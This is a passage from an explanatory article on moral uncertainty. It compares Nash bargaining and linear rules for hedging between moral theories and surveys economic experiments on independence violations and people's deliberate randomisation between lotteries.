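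Splitting money between theories can also fail. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is equally torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects of the two donations cancel out. Tossing a coin for the whole sum also has an expected value of zero under both theories. Malaria nets do some good under both theories, so the theories' representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

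### Units, stakes and irrelevant options

The linear rule needs an exchange rate between the theories' units. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) gives a counterexample to this rule and a larger family of rules, and argues that they fail because they falsely assume that comparing moral value between theories is meaningful. If that is right, anyone who wants to hedge between moral theories must either explain where a common unit comes from, so that she can trade one theory's losses against another's gains, or use a rule that doesn't need one and therefore can't account for one theory having far more at stake.

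The Nash rule takes the second course. Multiplying all of one theory's utilities by a thousand multiplies every score by the same constant, so the choice stays the same. This keeps theories the agent hardly believes from dominating her choice. Suppose the woman has only 1% credence in wild nature, but a unit of utility under that value is worth a thousand units under the other. With the earlier utilities of 1 and 0.2, the linear rule scores the reserve at about 10.2 and the hospital at about 3.0, so the reserve gets the farm. The Nash rule with the worst-case point gives the hospital a 99% chance of getting it.

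Ignoring the stakes also has a drawback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism. She likes meat only slightly more than vegetarian food, so it seems clear that she should abstain. But with only these two options and the worst-case point, under the Nash rule she eats meat with probability 60%.

The Nash rule can also let an improbable theory dominate, depending on the disagreement point. Suppose the woman is 99% sure of value 1, but having no agreement would score 0 on value 1 and 0.99 on value 2. Any lottery that gives the hospital more than a 1.25% chance would score below 0.99 on value 2, so the rule excludes it. The result is close to the best possible outcome for value 2, even though she hardly believes in it.

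A disagreement point that depends on the available options creates another problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who awards grants and is unsure whether animals matter morally.

| Proposal | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
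| Migraine research that injects rats with a huge number of random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Both theories rate the migraine research, which involves experiments on rats, no higher than any other proposal, so whether anyone submits it should make no difference. Suppose Abdullah has equal credences and uses the worst-case point. Without the migraine proposal, the disagreement point is (10, 0), and disease eradication has a product of gains of 5 × 9 = 45, the highest of any proposal or mixture. With the migraine proposal, the disagreement point drops to (−50, 0). Cash for poor communities then has a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication, so submitting the migraine proposal moves the money from disease eradication to poor communities.

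A linear rule that sets each theory's worst available option to 0 and its best to 1 makes the same switch. For both rules, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend first excluding any option if another is better according to one theory and at least as good according to the others. This excludes the migraine research, so disease eradication wins either way. A linear rule with a fixed exchange rate never has this problem, but it requires the comparison that Nissan-Rozen rejects.

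### One decision or several

The Nash rule's verdicts also depend on how many choices the agent considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. In the first choice, utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one, while common-sense morality strongly opposes it. In the second, utilitarianism strongly favours spending on extinction risk, while common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless.

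| | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, the Nash rule with the worst-case point requires her to toss a fair coin for each, which has an expected utility of zero on both theories. If she treats them as one decision with four options, the rule requires her to let the two die and spend the money on extinction risk, a combination with a utility of 9 on both theories. The linear rule leads to the same choices either way, provided the theories treat the two issues as separable. Newberry and Ord concede that their parliament has a similar weakness. If it votes on one narrow question at a time, it may choose a sequence of actions that is worse than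 another according to every theory, and a single vote on the agent's whole life would be too complicated to carry out.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the agent should consider together all the plans she can decide on now. Jenny should therefore settle both questions at once, since she easily can, but she needn't try to settle her whole life at once, since nobody can do that. This is sensible practical guidance, but it makes the right choice depend on how much the agent can keep in mind. Someone with the same credences and values who could plan further ahead might get a different answer to the same question.

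In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the Nash rule is inferior to at least one version of the linear rule. One reason was this dependence on how the agent groups her choices. The other was that the Nash rule treats a gamble between extremes as no worse than a real compromise with the same expected utilities. They thought the best argument for the Nash rule was that it resists domination by high-stakes theories. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two rules is better.

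Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that the complaint about gambles doesn't apply to the version of their theory without randomising. But under that version, the woman with the farm should give it to the hospital outright, so that version doesn't support her tossing a coin.

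## Experiments on independence and deliberate randomisation

Economists have given real people choices similar to that of the woman with the farm, mostly by asking students to choose between lotteries for money. These experiments can show how common a preference for mixing is, and whether people keep it once they understand what independence requires. They can also help to separate a real wish to randomise from mistakes, indifference and reluctance to decide, but they can't show that the preference is rational.

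### Violations of independence

Most of the evidence against independence comes from the Allais choices and a similar pattern, the common-ratio effect. The cautious agent of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed the common-ratio effect when it preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but chose the $4,000 gamble once both chances were a quarter as large. Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues reviewed 81 experiments on the Allais choices in 2022 and 143 on the common-ratio effect in 2023, and found that both effects depend on the design of the experiment, including the prizes and probabilities. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested 80 students for both effects with real payments. Only 25% showed either effect, a typical share for experiments with similar incentives.

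Careless choices can also look like the common-ratio effect. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility and slightly prefers the certain $3,000, but people make more mistakes when two options are closer in expected utility. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If people choose wrongly 20% of the time in the first choice and, independently, 40% of the time in the second, 32% will take the certain sum and then the riskier gamble, while only 12% will do the reverse. An experimenter might wrongly conclude from this asymmetry that people's preferences violate independence. Asking people how much each gamble is worth to them avoids the problem if their errors average out.

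Practice also reduces violations. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 choices among lotteries five times, without any feedback. In the last round, 40% made choices that fitted expected utility, nearly twice as many as in the first. Subjects who learned had higher cognitive ability than those who didn't. A defender of independence can therefore say some violations are beginners' mistakes. Many of the other subjects broke more basic rules too, since only 57.5% chose in line with any consistent ranking in the last round. Of those who did, about 70% also satisfied expected utility.

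None of this shows that anyone wants to choose at random. An experimenter can find out whether people rank a mixture above both of the options it combines only by letting them choose the mixture.

### Choosing a mixture directly

In many tests of alternatives to expected utility, including one by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho in 1994, people chose between two lotteries. Someone who would prefer a mixture of the two can't show it in such a choice. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, therefore gave 144 students in San Diego a slider with a different lottery at each end. Each position in between was a mixture of the two, and a pie chart showed the odds of winning $2, $10 or $30. Every student made 79 such choices, and the experimenters paid out one randomly selected decision from the session. Students earned about $23 on average, including $10 for turning up.

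Of the 144 students, 136 chose a mixture at least once, and only one student's choices fitted expected utility. An expected utility maximiser can choose a mixture if they are indifferent along the whole slider. But each slider corresponds to a line segment in the probability triangle, and an expected utility maximiser can be indifferent only along segments of a single slope, so mixing on segments with two different slopes rules out expected utility.

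The experiment also provides evidence against betweenness. Each segment ends at one of eight reference lotteries, and the segments from any one of these have different slopes. Under betweenness, the indifference curve through a reference lottery is a single straight line, so it can coincide with at most one of the segments from that lottery. An agent that satisfies betweenness would therefore be willing to mix on at most eight segments. Yet Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, an overview of such experiments, that mixtures made up roughly 45% of all choices. This is about 35 mixtures per student.

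Some of these mixtures may be accidents. The slider started in the middle, and any position other than the two ends counted as a mixture, even one that gave one lottery a 99% share. To reduce carelessness, Feldman and Rehbeck made students confirm each choice by typing it in. They also simulated choices that varied at random around the midpoint, and the students' choices came closer to a consistent ranking of lotteries than the simulated ones did. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation of the overall pattern, although the comparison doesn't show why students liked the mixtures.

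### Asking the same question three times

Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether people wish to randomise when they face the same choice repeatedly. They had 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, choose between lotteries that paid tokens worth 5 cents each. In some questions one lottery was clearly better, but in the "hard" questions neither was. One hard question offered a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that paid 45 tokens with probability 1/2 and 32 or 56 tokens with probability 1/4 each.

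In the first part of the experiment, the same question came up several times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, students knew in advance that they would answer a question three times in a row. The experimenters paid students for one randomly selected round from the two parts. A student who picked the first lottery twice and the second once therefore gave herself a two-thirds chance of getting the first if one of those three rounds was selected.

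When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71% when the repetitions came in a row. Almost all the changes were in hard questions.

Each question in the first part came up more than once, and on one of those occasions students could also pay one token for a computer to toss a fair coin between the lotteries. Twenty-nine percent of students did so at least once. The fee was small, about 2% of the average payment from the lotteries in the example, but an expected utility maximiser would never pay it. Some of the purchases were probably mistakes, since 4% of students bought a toss when one lottery was better by any standard.

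When the experimenters asked 26 students at the California Institute of Technology a single question three times, with prizes ten times as large, half of them also varied their answers. The wish to randomise therefore doesn't seem to depend on small stakes or on boredom after dozens of questions.

### Deriving varied answers from a preference for mixing

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger, Ortoleva and Gil Riella modelled such behaviour using the cautious agent from their earlier theorem. This agent values a gamble at its lowest certainty equivalent under several utility functions. As Agranov and Ortoleva explain it, the agent compares its options and every lottery over them. If it values one of the lotteries most, it varies its answers to match that lottery's probabilities.

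For example, the cautious agent described earlier valued a 20% chance of $4,000 at $535 and a 10% chance of $50,000 at $527. The mixture it values most gives the second gamble a probability of about 2.5% and is worth about $582. If an experimenter asks the agent to choose three times and pays out one answer at random, it can't match those odds. But choosing the $4,000 gamble twice and the $50,000 gamble once is worth $564, which is more than giving the same answer every time.

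The model explains why people don't vary their answers when one lottery pays more whatever happens. Every utility function favours that lottery, so a mixture of the two is worse under all of them. The model also predicts that people who mix will tend to make the Allais choices, because both behaviours come from having several utility functions. In the experiment, the correlation between the two was positive but weak, at 0.22 for questions asked in a row.

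### Error, indifference and responsibility

Other explanations of varied answers make different predictions. The first two rows of the table assume that people don't change their tastes or reconsider while answering the same question several times in a row.

| Explanation | Answers vary when far apart | Answers vary in a row | Pays for a toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes change over time | Yes | No | No |
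| Errors in comparing the lotteries | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Indifference | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Lotteries left unranked | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Avoiding responsibility | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Preference for mixing | Yes | Yes | If she can't randomise as well herself |

Changing tastes or errors could account for the 23% of students who varied their answers only when the repetitions were far apart, but not for the 61% who did so in both parts. Response times support the assumption behind this reasoning. When a hard question was repeated several times in a row, the median student took seven seconds over the first answer and two over each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data don't rule out tastes that change from one moment to the next. But even someone with such tastes would not pay for a coin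 toss if she maximised expected utility at each moment.

Indifference should produce varied answers mainly when two lotteries have nearly the same expected utility. In the experiment, whether a question was hard predicted variation much better than the difference in expected utility did. Of the 52 students who gave different answers when a question was repeated in a row and whose explanations the experimenters could classify, 41 said they had done so deliberately and only one mentioned indifference. But Dohmen and Gerasimou found that about half of the subjects who chose consistently throughout their experiment were indifferent between at least two lotteries, so indifference may be more common than people's explanations suggest.

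Someone who leaves two lotteries unranked may also toss a coin to choose between them. She may even pay a little to do so if she ranks one option above another only when all the utility functions she considers agree. Evidence that people randomise is therefore also evidence for incomplete preferences, as Agranov and Ortoleva point out in their overview. Occasionally paying for a toss doesn't distinguish incompleteness from a strict preference for mixing. Incompleteness would have a harder time explaining why an agent regularly paid for tosses when it could have avoided the fee.

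The economists Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker suggest that people randomise to avoid responsibility, letting a coin decide so that the result won't be their fault. Few of the students in Los Angeles gave this reason. Among those who said they varied their answers deliberately, about 70% mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk, while 10–12% wanted to delegate the decision. But such explanations can be confused. One student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". Since only one round counts, varying the answers can't raise the expected payment above that of the better lottery.

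Paying students for one randomly chosen round can also make their answers harder to interpret. This method gives students who maximise expected utility a reason to treat each question separately. A student who violates independence might instead treat the whole session as one lottery and hedge between questions. Varied answers to one question would then be weaker evidence of how that student ranks the two lotteries in that question.

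### People who mix even when it costs them

*Stable Randomization*, by Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, gives a stronger reason for caution. In the experiment, 84 students at Ohio State University made the same choice 20 times on one screen, and each was paid for one randomly selected choice from the session. Some questions offered two bets on a ball drawn from a cage of 20. For example, one bet might pay $25 on 15 of the balls and the other $25 on the remaining five, with $5 for losing either bet. A student who always picks the first bet has a 75% chance of winning. If she picks it only 15 times out of 20, her chance falls to 62.5%, which costs her $2.50 on average. Nearly 70% of students mixed the two bets in at least one question of this kind.

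A quasi-concave preference can't explain this if the student also prefers a higher chance of $25 to a lower one, because any mixture of the two bets gives a lower chance than the better bet alone. A false belief that the balls will balance out can't explain it either, because students mixed just as much in a variant where a single draw determined the result of all 20 bets. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, nobody varied their answer when a question was repeated in a row and one lottery was sure to pay more. The results may differ because the worse bet at Ohio State wins on exactly the balls where the better bet loses, so students can imagine regretting the better bet.

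Some of this mixing is a mistake that people can unlearn. In another variant, students made the 20 choices one at a time and found out after each whether it was the one that counted. The share who mixed with a worse bet fell by more than 20 percentage points, to around 40%, and stayed there when they returned to the original format. But mixing did not decline when the choice was between a risky bet and $15 for certain, where neither option is obviously better. In an online version, instructions strongly suggesting that the researchers wanted people not to mix had no effect on mixing, so students probably weren't mixing to please the experimenters.

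Mixing also seems to be a stable habit. Besides choosing between the two kinds of bets, students played games against opponents whose overall pattern of play they knew and games against opponents in the room. Of the students, 52% mixed in all four settings and 17% mixed in none. Agranov and colleagues show that no model in which people care only about the final odds can account for all of these results. A student who mixes on a hard question may therefore be following the same general habit that leads her to mix when one bet is worse, rather than carefully weighing the two options.

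In a recent replication, *Beyond Noise*, however, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) again found that people vary their answers, but neither the difficulty of the task nor the mental effort it required explained this. People randomised when noticeable features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of the best and worst prizes, favoured different options. This is closer to the woman's situation, in which two things that matter to her favour different gifts. But the features of a money lottery all concern how much money someone will get, and people need not doubt that money is worth having.

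### Testing for quasi-concave preferences

If a person sometimes chooses a mixture, her choices as a whole may still not fit any quasi-concave ranking. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, provide a way to check. For any finite set of options, the test works as follows:

1. Suppose the person has quasi-concave preferences. Some option in the set is the worst, and every mixture of the options is at least as good as it is.
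2. Collect all these mixtures. Add anything that the person ranks at least as high as one of them, then add all mixtures of what has been collected so far, and repeat. Everything in the collection must be at least as good as the worst option.
3. If the person strictly prefers each option in the set to something in the collection, none of them can be the worst. No quasi-concave preference then fits her choices.

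If at least one option in every finite set could be the worst, some quasi-concave preference does fit.

Suppose someone would rather give the hospital a 30% chance of getting the farm than a 45% chance, and would rather give it a 70% chance than a 60% chance. Together these choices violate quasi-concavity, although neither compares a mixture with both of its ingredients. The 45% and 60% lotteries are both mixtures of the 30% and 70% lotteries, so quasi-concavity requires each to be at least as good as the worse of those two. If the 30% lottery is worse, the first choice contradicts this, and if the 70% lottery is worse, the second choice does.

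Checking every subset of 20 options would take over a million steps, but Quah and Tang's algorithm needs at most 20. An experimenter can also assume that people prefer lotteries with better chances of higher prizes. The test doesn't allow for mistakes, so a single careless answer can make a person fail. Passing doesn't show that a person prefers to randomise, because an expected utility maximiser passes too. Failing is more informative, since it means that no form of caution about several utility functions can explain the recorded preferences.

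### Whether people accept the axiom

Leonard Savage decided on reflection that his own Allais choices had been a mistake. In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested whether other people would do the same. They described several axioms to their subjects in abstract terms, asked whether they wanted to follow them, and then gave them choices in which they could break those axioms. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that between 82% and 90% of those subjects endorsed the standard axioms. When subjects had broken an axiom they endorsed, nearly four times as many changed their choices to match it as withdrew their endorsement.

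Critics argued that this design favoured the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck had presented the axioms alongside meaningless and opposite rules, which may have made the axioms look better. Only people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it could revise their choices, so the results left out those who had rejected the axiom from the start.

Herweg and colleagues removed both features in an experiment with 349 students in Bonn. The students first decided whether each of four axioms should determine their choice in an unseen question. They then made 20 choices between lotteries, and finally saw their earlier decisions together and could change any of them. One decision counted for payment, and students earned about €26 on average.

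One of the four axioms was branch independence, the part of independence that the Allais choices violate. Under this axiom, changing a payment that two lotteries share should not affect which one a person prefers. The other three were stochastic dominance (preferring better chances of higher payments), transitivity, and consistency (treating lotteries with the same odds alike). The table gives results for the 237 students who saw how the payments of the two lotteries lined up.

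| Axiom | Endorsed at the start | Broken at least once | Intentional share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% |

A violation counted as a mistake if the student ended up endorsing the axiom and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still broke it. By this standard, students broke branch independence intentionally far more often than by mistake. The intentional share was similar, at 87%, among the 112 students who saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format.

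The classification probably overstates how firmly people reject the axiom. A student who declined it at the start, broke it and then changed nothing counted as violating it intentionally, even if she only wanted to finish. In about 71% of the intentional cases, across all four axioms, the student did not change her mind about the axiom. A student who declined also kept control of a choice she had not yet seen, which she might want even if she found the axiom sensible. When Herweg and colleagues counted only students who had endorsed branch independence at the start, the intentional share fell to 63% and no longer differed statistically significantly from the share of mistakes.

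Endorsing an axiom also did little to make people follow it. Of the students who endorsed branch independence, 44% broke it, compared with 38% of those who didn't, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Students may not have seen how the abstract rule applied to the lotteries in front of them. Other experiments that made the connection explicit had mixed results. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse confronted people with arguments about their own choices, and many of the violations persisted. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues showed people the same choice in simple and compound form, and participants on average revised their answers towards independence.

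These results are only indirectly relevant to a preference for mixing, because none of the four axioms in the Bonn experiment involves a mixture. The closest evidence on whether people would give up mixing after reflection comes from the Ohio State variant in which students made one choice at a time. They learned to mix less with worse bets but kept mixing between a risky bet and a certain sum.

### Choices closer to conflicts of value

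Some experiments use choices that affect other people as well as oneself. Agranov and Ortoleva asked 57 students to choose three times in a row between $13 each for themselves and two others, and a split of $17, $27 and $1, which is unequal but pays more in total. They paid 12 of the students, selected at random. Across the three rounds, 42% of students changed their answer at least once, close to the share for many of the hard lottery questions.

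Their 2022 overview describes two related studies in which one person decides how much money another receives. Alvaro Sandroni, Sandra Ludwig and Philipp Kircher offered people a choice between €7.50 for themselves alone, €5 for both people, and a coin toss between the two. About a third chose to randomise. When the choice was between money or a mug for themselves, only 6% did. Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong let people choose any mixture of two ways of dividing money, and about half chose a mixture.

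These people may have been torn between self-interest and fairness, as the woman is torn between human welfare and wild nature. But a toss also gives the other person a chance of being paid, so they may have randomised just to treat that person more fairly. The woman has no such reason to randomise, because her values are not people who could be owed a chance. The mug study suggests that fairness to others matters here, because hardly anyone randomised when nobody else was affected.

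A field experiment on donations is closer to her problem. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, Xing Zhang and Zhong found that potential donors gave 20% more if they could toss a coin to decide which of two charities received the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubted that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin, but this result suggests that at least some donors like having that option. It doesn't show why they like it, which may be because they want to give each charity a chance or just because they are glad not to have to choose.

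Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker studied a decision with larger consequences, applying to university in Germany. Applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and only one would count. Although applicants had no strategic reason to submit different rankings, 14% did. In the laboratory, 28% of subjects gave different answers when they made the same choice twice, and 53% let a free coin flip decide. An applicant may be unsure whether she cares more about the course or about living near her family, so a wish to hedge between values could explain inconsistent rankings. But errors or reluctance to take responsibility could also explain them, and most applicants gave consistent rankings.

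Agranov and Ortoleva's overview lists no study that presents people with a moral dilemma and lets them randomise. The experiments above also don't measure people's credences in different values, so they can't show whether someone with a settled credence of 0.6 in one value would still pay for a toss. Results about money may also be a poor guide to dilemmas in which every option does harm. Early findings by Agranov, Kübler, Ortoleva and Weizsäcker suggest that the same people who like to randomise over gains dislike randomising over losses.
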